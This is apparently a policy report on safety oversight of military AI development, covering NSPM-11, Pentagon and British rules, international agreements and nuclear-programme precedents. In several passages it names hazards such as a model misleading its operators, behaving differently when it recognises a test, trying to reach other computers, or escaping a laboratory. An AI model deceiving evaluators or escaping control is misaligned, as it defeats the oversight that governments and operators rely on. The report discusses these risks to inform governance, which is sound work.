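Steerability means the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment, which military policies rarely mention. Requiring officials to demonstrate both steerability and controllability before using a model would help prevent loss of control, but the memorandum sets no threshold for either. The requirement also concerns AI that agencies have "adopted", which may not include models still in training.

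The testing duties are mainly about whether AI works and stays secure. Agencies must test for confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. None of these tests covers dangerous abilities, so a model could do well on all five and still be able to help somebody make a biological weapon. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to send standard testing methods to two White House officials. These methods may cover more than the five qualities, but the agencies need to publish them only "where appropriate".

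The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or with lost or leaked data. It never uses the phrase again, though the classified annex may. Under that definition, it would not clearly count as an incident if a model performed well while misleading its operators.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the memorandum, NSPM-11. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that under President Biden, frontier models went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body, for voluntary testing. NSPM-11 brings testing into the security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract.

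For a purchased model this could be an improvement, because the agencies can test it on secret tasks and refuse to pay if it fails. It helps much less with a model the Pentagon builds itself, because there is no contract to enforce and the testers and developers may both report to the defence secretary. Nguyen urges Congress to write the assurance rules into law and fund independent evaluation, rather than leave the work to the executive alone.

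Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, because the emphasis on human responsibility within the chain of command matches the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is more critical. NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the Biden memorandum's accompanying framework, which prohibited certain uses, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk.

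Horowitz is right about the principles, but the loss of the framework matters more for safety. A programme manager can check a planned use against a list of prohibitions, but can do little with a general instruction to be accountable. Horowitz also questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that the bans on censorship and surveillance come with no dedicated oversight or reporting, which leaves commanders and agency heads to enforce them.

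NSPM-11, like most presidential orders, creates no rights that outsiders can enforce in court. A person under AI surveillance could still sue under the Constitution or a privacy statute, but a breach of the memorandum alone would not be grounds for a suit.

### Speed, and three documents due in September

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 works against most of these rules. GAO says it gives priority to developing AI quickly, and Hegseth's memorandum calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth had given the reasoning two months earlier, in a speech on buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed purchases so that troops have the equipment they need.

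This argument is a serious one when applied to drones and radios, because soldiers die when equipment arrives late, and a bad purchase usually harms only the programme and the units that use it. It applies poorly to a frontier model, because the harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model would spread beyond the programme that took the risk.

NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline, which fell on September 3, for three documents that would show how the administration balances speed and caution.

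The first was an update to Directive 3000.09. It was still pending when Tan wrote about it in late July, and no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon did issue other AI guidance in the meantime. Its procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

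Those who feared a hasty revision may welcome the delay. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that an update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets, which the present directive barely covers. Horowitz considered an update sensible because the technology had changed, but thought its merit would depend on its contents. Congress may act first, since a Senate panel has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

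The second document was a policy on governing AI in national security systems. It could restore some of what the Biden framework contained, because under NSPM-11 it should be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for AI in civilian agencies. No public version seems to have appeared. The third was the classified annex. Outsiders cannot tell whether the White House finished it on time or what it requires, including whether it has strict rules on training dangerous models or none at all.

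### The British alternative

Britain's Ministry of Defence has an internal directive, JSP 936, on "dependable" AI. Its title refers to AI in defence generally, while Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. A British military laboratory training a general-purpose model would therefore find it harder than an American one to argue that the main rulebook did not apply.

The UK Ministry of Defence also takes advice from some outsiders. Its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an ethics advisory panel with members from universities, industry and civil society as well as defence. The panel helped write the ministry's AI principles, advised on its 2022 AI strategy and had met ten times by the time of the report. By contrast, the working group behind the Pentagon's weapons reviews admits only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. The British panel can notice a problem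 that insiders have missed or prefer not to raise, but it only advises, so ministers and commanders would still decide whether to stop.

### How the rules deal with four hazards

American rules for defence programmes are strongest against theft, because the armed forces have their own reasons to keep secrets. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protection from design through deployment, including training. The fiscal 2026 defence act also requires a policy for securing the Pentagon's AI against unauthorised access and tampering with training data.

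Misbehaviour during training gets much less attention. The act orders a task force to develop isolated computing environments for AI experiments, which would help to contain a model that tried to reach other computers. However, the public rules do not require laboratories to train their most capable models in such environments, or to stop when a model behaves alarmingly.

Deception of evaluators is an even harder problem. Military testers have experience with enemies who jam sensors or set up decoys, which the directive tells them to expect, but not with a weapon that behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Monitoring might catch the difference, but only once the model is in use.

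When the government itself misuses AI, the people who enforce the rules may be the ones breaking them. NSPM-11 bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but as Nguyen notes, it does not settle who decides what is lawful.

| Hazard | Closest internal rule | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen model weights | NSPM-11's baseline security practices; the AI security policy in the fiscal 2026 defence act | Outsiders cannot check how well a secret laboratory follows them |
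| Misbehaviour during training | NSPM-11's call for research on controllability; isolated environments under the defence act | No public rule requires a halt, and Directive 3000.09 usually applies too late or not at all |
| Deception of evaluators | Directive 3000.09's search for unexpected behaviour, for weapons only | No public rule names the hazard; the framework for testing models is not due until June 2027 |
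| Misuse by the government itself | Legal review of weapons; NSPM-11's bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance | The chain of command enforces the bans on itself |

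## Do international agreements cover military AI?

No treaty in force sets safety rules for how a military trains a general-purpose model. The main civilian agreements on AI exclude defence, and those made for armed forces are voluntary or unfinished and mostly concern weapons. A treaty would be harder to escape than a government's own directives, which the government can rewrite whenever it likes, because a treaty binds the government itself and gives other countries grounds to object.

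### Agreements that leave defence out

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Countries that join must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention. Unlike the military exemption in the EU's AI Act, the article does not use the word "exclusively", so if a model had both military and civilian customers, lawyers would have to argue about which activities were defence matters.

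The European Commission (2025) traces the exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, its 1949 founding treaty, which keeps defence out of all the organisation's work. The exclusion therefore does not reflect a judgement that military AI is safe or that other rules suffice. Governments wanting a treaty on military AI would probably have to negotiate it elsewhere.

The convention has a separate, weaker exclusion for national security. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The defence exclusion has no such condition. It is unclear which exclusion would apply to the US National Security Agency, which collects intelligence but is part of the Pentagon.

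A third exclusion, which also applies to civilians, matters more for developing frontier models. The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a model in its own data centre would usually fall outside the convention until it released the model. Deleting the defence clause would therefore bring armies' use of AI under the convention, but would have little effect on the training of military models.

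In August 2025 the United Nations also excluded military AI when it set up a scientific panel to assess AI research and a global dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". The General Assembly adopted it without a vote. An earlier draft specifically excluded the "development or use" of AI for military purposes. The final text drops those words, but its general limit still excludes both.

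Even without the limit, neither body could have restrained a military programme, since both can only report and discuss. The limit's main effect is a loss of information. The panel can review evidence that civilian models deceive their evaluators, and a military laboratory using the same methods could learn from it. But the panel has no mandate to ask what that laboratory has found in its own models.

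### Voluntary promises by armed forces

The main agreement written for militaries is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The declaration is more relevant here than most weapons talks because it covers development as well as use. States promise to have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, to test military AI throughout its life, and to be able to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. But the tests are tied to "explicit, well-defined uses". This phrase comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles, and it suits general-purpose models badly in both documents.

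The declaration is not legally binding, and it created no inspection body, so a state could ignore it without anyone finding out. The February draft included a call for states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text left this out.

Summits on responsible military AI have produced similar texts. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the latest summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, support fell to 35 states, and the United States did not endorse the text. China endorsed neither text. The Spanish document encourages testing, clear chains of command and the exchange of information about national oversight, but lets each government decide how much national security allows it to share.

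### The decision in Geneva

The most formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On November 21, 2026, they told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

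The proposal became weaker as the conference approached. In early October a group of seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On October 23 Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Schialer's version still called the work a negotiation, but some countries objected to that word in Geneva and settled for "elaborate", the conference's president explained (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*).

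Most governments wanted stronger rules. Løvold reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons three weeks earlier, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The consensus rule let the countries with the technology block a binding agreement without persuading the others.

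A majority of countries could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 after talks under it had disappointed them. Many countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An AI treaty without those three would not cover the military programmes most likely to build an advanced model.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The presidents of the United States and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In the same interview, Bessent described a narrower promise that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions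 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These commitments are quite different. If humans must be involved in every military decision, a drone that picks its own targets would be hard to justify, although the Pentagon's directive allows such weapons after senior review. A lawyer could argue that the soldier who launched the drone was involved. The narrower promise would hardly affect the drone, because a general would already have ordered the operation.

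In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own view and does not describe a promise about military decisions. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). No joint text of the military promise seems to exist, and neither government has explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

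Xi's remark is vaguer than Bessent's but more relevant to loss of control. An AI system could escape from a laboratory without anybody using it to make a military decision. Keeping AI "always" under human control would cover that case if either country treated Xi's remark as an obligation.

The two countries put more in writing in September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, whose next exchange was due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The incident channel could be useful if a military model escaped and spread through foreign networks, because officials would know whom to call. But the list does not define an AI incident or require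 either side to report one, and a government might be reluctant to admit that a secret programme had gone wrong.

### Rules for weapons and rules for laboratories

Even a strong treaty from Geneva might not cover general-purpose AI models. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects the talks to separate the weapons that the law of war forbids from those it allows under regulation. A general-purpose model that writes code and plans supply routes is not a weapon in that sense. Like the Pentagon's directive, the treaty might apply to such a model only after engineers had built it into a weapon.

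In 1995, the convention's parties adopted a protocol on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite it as a success. The protocol prohibits using these lasers in war and transferring them to others, but it does not prohibit developing them.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons during development, but the review covers only whether using them would be lawful. A model could pass that review and still be easy to steal or hard to control. The United States is not a party to the protocol.

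The Geneva talks could still help indirectly. If a treaty required commanders to be able to predict what a weapon will do and to stop it, armies would have a reason to demand controllable models from developers. This would work best for models bought as parts of weapons. A laboratory that trained a model for research or intelligence work would face little of this pressure.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

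The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a treaty on developing military AI could fail, even if governments agreed to one. Unlike the laser protocol, the convention bans development as well as production and stockpiling, and it does not exempt armed forces. Countries may keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease and attack.

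The treaty has the authority to bind military programmes, but it has no inspections, so outsiders cannot see whether a programme complies. A country that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the main suspect, could use its veto to block a complaint.

The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Around 1973 its leaders founded Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian medicines while it secretly developed weapons. The wider programme, which also included laboratories run by the military and other ministries, employed roughly 60,000 people at its height, by common estimates. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made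 about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise.

The most famous evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not send anyone to investigate. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, an expert on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible after discussing it with Soviet doctors in the 1980s.

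Meselson changed his mind once he could investigate at the site. In 1992 and 1993 he led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the compound, and animals had died farther along the same line. By then the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had acknowledged that the military was responsible, 13 years after the deaths and only after the Soviet state had collapsed.

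Sverdlovsk was a safety failure as well as a breach of the treaty. The secrecy around the weapons kept doctors treating the victims from learning the cause of the outbreak, and no outside regulator existed to inspect the compound beforehand. A military AI laboratory could repeat this pattern without intending harm. If a model escaped, its operators might conceal the incident to protect the programme, denying other countries the chance to respond.

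Treaties may still be useful, since most parties seem to have complied with this one, and the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. But the treaty depended on each government's willingness to obey it, and it did not stop the largest programme.

Governments spent about six years negotiating a verification protocol that would add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while learning secrets about biological defence and commercial research. AI companies and armies could raise the same two objections to foreign inspectors, who might see a model's weights or a weapon's weaknesses.

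### A missile treaty with inspections

The same Soviet government accepted much more intrusive checks on its missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two superpowers gave up land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors visited to check the lists and watch the missiles being destroyed. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

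One arrangement let inspectors check for a banned product at a site that made a similar permitted one, a problem AI inspectors would also face. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates around the clock. They could measure large containers as they left and X-ray their contents, without touring the production lines or learning everything about the permitted missile.

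In the late 1980s, Moscow destroyed missiles under inspection but kept developing germ weapons, which were not inspected. Inspections probably explain much of the difference, but the missile treaty also suited Soviet leaders who wanted to spend less on arms, and large missiles are easier to count than flasks of bacteria.

The treaty's later history is weaker evidence for the value of inspections. They ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Continued inspections might not have revealed a violation, because they had covered only sites that the parties declared, and a new missile could have come from somewhere else.

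AI resembles both cases in some ways. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity, so the site is hard to hide and can be counted like a missile factory. The work inside is more like that of a germ laboratory, because the same computers can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and a thief or an official could carry the finished weights away on a few drives. Inspectors who only counted data centres would therefore miss most of what matters. They would need an equivalent of the X-ray machine at Votkinsk that could show what a training run was producing without giving away the model.

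## How was safety regulated when nuclear technology had a military and a civilian side?

Since 1975 an outside regulator has licensed American nuclear power stations. It has never had authority over the reactors in Navy ships, and has had almost none over the factories that made nuclear weapons. The factories left contamination that will cost more than $500 billion to clean up, while the Navy, by its own account, has run reactors for seventy years without an accident. The lack of an outside regulator cannot by itself explain why their safety records differ.

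### One commission for bombs and power stations

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body that took over the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories from the Army on January 1, 1947. The AEC owned the country's reactors, made the explosive material for its bombs and wrote the safety rules for both. Its commissioners were independent of the armed forces, but most of their work was the weapons programme, so civilian control did not provide an outside check.

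A 1954 law let private companies own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC had to both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and by the early 1970s many critics thought it was putting promotion first. Congress abolished the commission in October 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors. The weapons factories moved to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977, and they continued to regulate themselves.

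Whether a US reactor needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission depended more on who owned it than on how dangerous it was. The N Reactor at Hanford, a government site in Washington State, made plutonium for the weapons programme and also supplied steam to generate electricity. It did not need a licence, but a commercial reactor that opened on the same site in 1984 did.

The Atomic Energy Act still generally lets DOE regulate defence-related nuclear facilities and radioactive waste, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, by DOE official Sosson (2026), quotes the statute's description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these facilities.

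### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Hanford began making plutonium in 1944 and eventually produced about two thirds of the supply for American weapons. Its engineers put the most radioactive liquid waste into underground tanks meant to be temporary and poured much of the rest into the ground. The tanks still hold about 55 million gallons of waste, according to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* (2026), and dozens of the older ones have probably leaked.

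The site's managers also released radiation on purpose. In December 1949, because the Air Force wanted to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants, they processed fuel that had cooled for a few weeks instead of the usual three months or so. They let thousands of curies of radioactive iodine drift over nearby farms and towns. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 15 curies. People living downwind found out about the 1949 release in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of old records under local pressure. An internal safety office would have had trouble preventing this release, because the programme itself had ordered it.

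The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores from 1952. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and again in 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists tested the surrounding soil and found plutonium well beyond the fence, but the plant kept operating for another twenty years.

On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched the Rocky Flats plant for evidence of environmental crimes. They got in by arranging a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat. Rockwell, which ran the plant for the Department of Energy (DOE), pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no DOE officials. Plutonium work stopped in late 1989 and never resumed. In 1991 a federal court found that DOE had stored residues at the plant without the hazardous waste permit the law required (*Sierra Club v.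 Department of Energy*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1991).

Military nuclear programs are usually said to have put production ahead of safety. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites a Library of Congress report which found that urgency about the nuclear deterrent had made safety a secondary concern. The people responsible for producing plutonium also decided what safety precautions to take.

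### What the clean-up will cost

The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Department of Energy's (DOE) liability at $538.6 billion on September 30, 2025. DOE thinks the remaining work could last until 2122. In fiscal 1997, the estimate for the entire federal government was $212 billion, according to GAO.

This liability is a poor measure of what self-regulation cost. It includes civilian energy research, and any plutonium factory, however well run, would have left waste and radioactive buildings. The total also depends on the method of clean-up. GAO thinks turning more of Hanford's waste into grout, a kind of concrete, could save up to $210 billion. The total leaves out some badly contaminated places because nobody knows how to clean them. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit*, auditors approved DOE's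 2025 accounts except for the liabilities at Hanford and several other sites.

The liability shows that the programme passed much of its cost to later taxpayers. If a regulator had insisted on sound tanks in 1950, plutonium would have been more expensive at the time, and the government might have chosen to make less of it.

### How outside rules reached the weapons plants

The first important outside check on the Department of Energy's (DOE) weapons plants came from a general hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. In May 1983 DOE admitted that its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE under the act.

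DOE replied that the waste law did not apply to activities or substances covered by the Atomic Energy Act, and that complying would mean revealing secrets. After the suit began, Justice Department lawyers suggested narrower exceptions, under which DOE could refuse a particular requirement if, for example, it conflicted with secrecy rules for nuclear data or prevented authorised nuclear work. In April 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal judge ruled that Y-12 had to obey the waste law.

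The ruling covered only part of the waste at these plants, much of which is radioactive material mixed with toxic chemicals. The waste law covers the chemicals, and the EPA can let states enforce it, but the radioactive material remains under the Atomic Energy Act and therefore under DOE. A state inspector can order DOE to deal with the solvent in a drum but has no authority over the plutonium mixed into it.

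States also lacked a way to punish violations. Ohio sued over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald, but in April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of the waste and water laws. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which exposed federal agencies to fines under the waste law and required DOE to plan how to treat its mixed waste.

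These powers are still in use. On December 4, 2026, New Mexico's environment department moved to revoke a hazardous waste permit at the country's only underground repository for nuclear waste, according to Bryan, in *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab*. DOE has nowhere else to dispose of the plutonium-contaminated waste from its weapons work, so the state can put real pressure on a bomb factory even though it could never have licensed one.

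### A safety board that can only advise

Nuclear safety proper, such as preventing fires and accidental chain reactions, needed a separate reform. The accidents at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl power stations had weakened public trust in nuclear operators generally, which helped bring scrutiny to weapons plants. In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, with seats for five experts whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board covers about 100 facilities at ten sites and has a staff of about 110, including resident inspectors at five of them.

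The board cannot write regulations, impose fines or close a plant. Its main power is to make a formal recommendation, under a procedure that the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out:

1. The board sends the energy secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It then sends the final version and publishes it, except for classified parts.
3. The secretary has 45 days after publication, or up to 90 with an extension, to accept or reject it in writing.
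4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board repeats or revises its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must explain it to six committees of Congress.

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president decides instead of the secretary. Even after accepting a recommendation, the secretary can report that it is impracticable because of the budget or would affect the number of weapons the country needs. The procedure only makes it embarrassing for a secretary to ignore good advice.

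Embarrassment was often enough to make DOE act. By the board's own account, DOE and its contractors cooperated fully for most of three decades. In its latest recommendation, from January 2024, the board pointed out that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material went off a steep cliff. Allegations from workers led it to investigate components that keep bombs safe during assembly at the Pantex plant in Texas, where it found 19 ways to improve safety. But when DOE rejected a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers from radioactive tritium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the board could only ask for yearly reports on progress.

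Two outside reviews in 2018 blamed quarrels between the board's members for its low morale and declining influence. The board has since carried out most of the reviewers' recommendations.

The board has had fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum since January 2025, and only one since October 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The Spokesman-Review reported that the board can offer only informal advice after a year without a quorum, so its power to make formal recommendations should have lapsed in January 2026. Patricia Lee was still the only member that July (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*).

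That month Lee (2026) told Congress that DOE had explicitly refused eight requests for access in six months, and called the problems the most significant in the board's history. The statute entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access", but DOE officials removed its staff from a regular safety call and blacked out parts of reports on the Nevada site where scientists experiment with plutonium. They also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex. They said the material was internal, concerned decisions not yet made, or went beyond the board's remit. Such reasons can be legitimate, since officials need some room to argue in private. But the board had attended some of these meetings for years, and it had to abandon a review of the testers that protect bombs at Pantex from stray electricity.

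The Department of Energy (DOE) is increasing weapons production while rewriting its safety rules. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) links DOE's refusals to give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board full access to a DOE initiative called Project Velocity, which the association believes is meant to weaken safety rules and oversight. Although DOE typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year, the board had suspended many of its routine public reports by late July (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, 2026). In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) still reported restrictions in Nevada. DOE has also remade the citizens' board that advised it on Hanford for over 30 years (The Spokesman-Review, *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on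 Hanford*, 2026).

The board declined because the White House left its seats empty and DOE stopped answering its letters, even though Congress did not repeal its powers. A similar board for military AI could decline in the same way.

### Forty years without an outside check

How long it took before outsiders could intervene depends on what counts as a check. In this table, the check is the first body outside the programme with legal power to investigate it, advise it formally or give it orders.

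| Activity | Began | First outside check | Delay in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury use at Y-12 | 1950 | Court ruling on hazardous waste, 1984 | 34 |
| Plutonium work at Rocky Flats | 1952 | Law creating the safety board, 1988 | 36 |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | 1944 | Law creating the safety board, 1988 | 44 |
| Commercial power stations | 1957 | NRC, 1975 | 18 |

The comparison in the table overstates the effect of military status on chemical waste. Private factories also dumped chemicals freely until the 1970s, and the EPA's main rules under the 1976 waste law took effect only in November 1980, so the weapons plants held them off for less than four years after everyone else had to comply. But the table understates how weak the weapons programme's oversight was compared with that of commercial reactors. Commercial reactors needed AEC licences from the beginning, and the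 AEC's regulatory staff, whatever their conflicts of interest, were reviewing other organisations' reactors rather than the AEC's own.

### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactors are the best evidence that a military programme can be safe without an outside regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license them, and the 1988 law that created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board excludes the naval programme from the board's remit. Since the submarine Nautilus first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, the Navy has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

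Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, killing 228 people. The Navy does not blame a reactor accident for either loss, but Thresher's reactor probably shut down while the submarine was flooding, and the loss of propulsion may have contributed to the crew's deaths. The Navy has also admitted small leaks, such as those it found aboard Houston in 2008. Outsiders depend on the Navy for most of this record, though a serious accident in a foreign port would be hard to hide.

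The Navy's lack of reactor accidents is only weak evidence that its reactors are safer than licensed ones, which are also much larger. American power stations have had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in the Navy's 7,000 reactor-years is 7,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1.4. If accidents happen at random, the chance of having none is e^−1.4, or about one in four. The record does make it unlikely that naval reactors are far more dangerous, because at twice the civilian accident rate, the chance of having none would be only about 6 percent.

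The Navy also compares well on clean-up costs, with qualifications. GAO reports that the naval reactor programme had an estimated $6.5 billion in liabilities at its four DOE-owned sites in fiscal 2025, about 1 percent of DOE's total. But the Pentagon accounts separately for disposing of the ships, and DOE's clean-up office inherited waste from reprocessing naval fuel. The Navy also never had to make plutonium, which is far dirtier than running a reactor.

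### Why one navy did better than another

The Soviet navy also regulated its own reactors, with fatal results. In July 1961 the reactor cooling system failed on the submarine K-19, which had no built-in backup. Men went into the reactor compartment to build one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. Nine died after a reactor accident on K-27 in 1968. In August 1985 workers refuelling a submarine near Vladivostok lifted its reactor lid too far, pulling out the control rods and causing an explosion that killed ten people. The government kept these accidents secret for years, which made it hard for other crews to learn from them.

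The US Army is a closer comparison with the Navy because it worked under the same AEC in the same years. It had its own small reactors for remote bases, and on January 3, 1961, one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators. One operator had pulled the central control rod out too far by hand, and the design allowed that single rod to start a runaway reaction.

The difference owed a lot to Hyman Rickover, the engineer and admiral who ran the naval programme from its beginnings until 1982. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so admirals who wanted to move faster could not simply overrule him, and he had strong allies in Congress. His office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. It closely supervised the companies that built the reactors, trained the crews and examined them regularly. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who wanted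 to serve on nuclear ships.

President Reagan put this arrangement into an executive order in February 1982, and Congress later made it law. The director answers to both the Navy and DOE and serves for eight years, much longer than most admirals stay in one job, so a director who cuts corners has to deal with the consequences. The programme has also sent new designs to the NRC and its advisory committee for review, without being bound by their advice.

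The Navy also had reasons for caution that the weapons plants lacked. Its sailors lived beside their reactors, and an accident could have closed foreign ports to every nuclear ship and might have ended the programme. At the Hanford weapons plant, by contrast, the harm fell mainly on workers and neighbours who did not know about it. Soviet sailors also lived beside their reactors, so danger to the crew cannot have been enough to make a navy careful. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up with the American fleet and sent submarines to sea before they were ready.

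### Bombs in accidents and locks on bombs

Nuclear weapons themselves presented two problems. A bomb might explode in an accident, and somebody might use one without orders.

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb was more than 200 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. One came down by parachute and went through several of the steps that normally precede an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit could have defeated it. Although the switch had worked as intended, Jones argued that a bomb's safety should not depend on a single switch.

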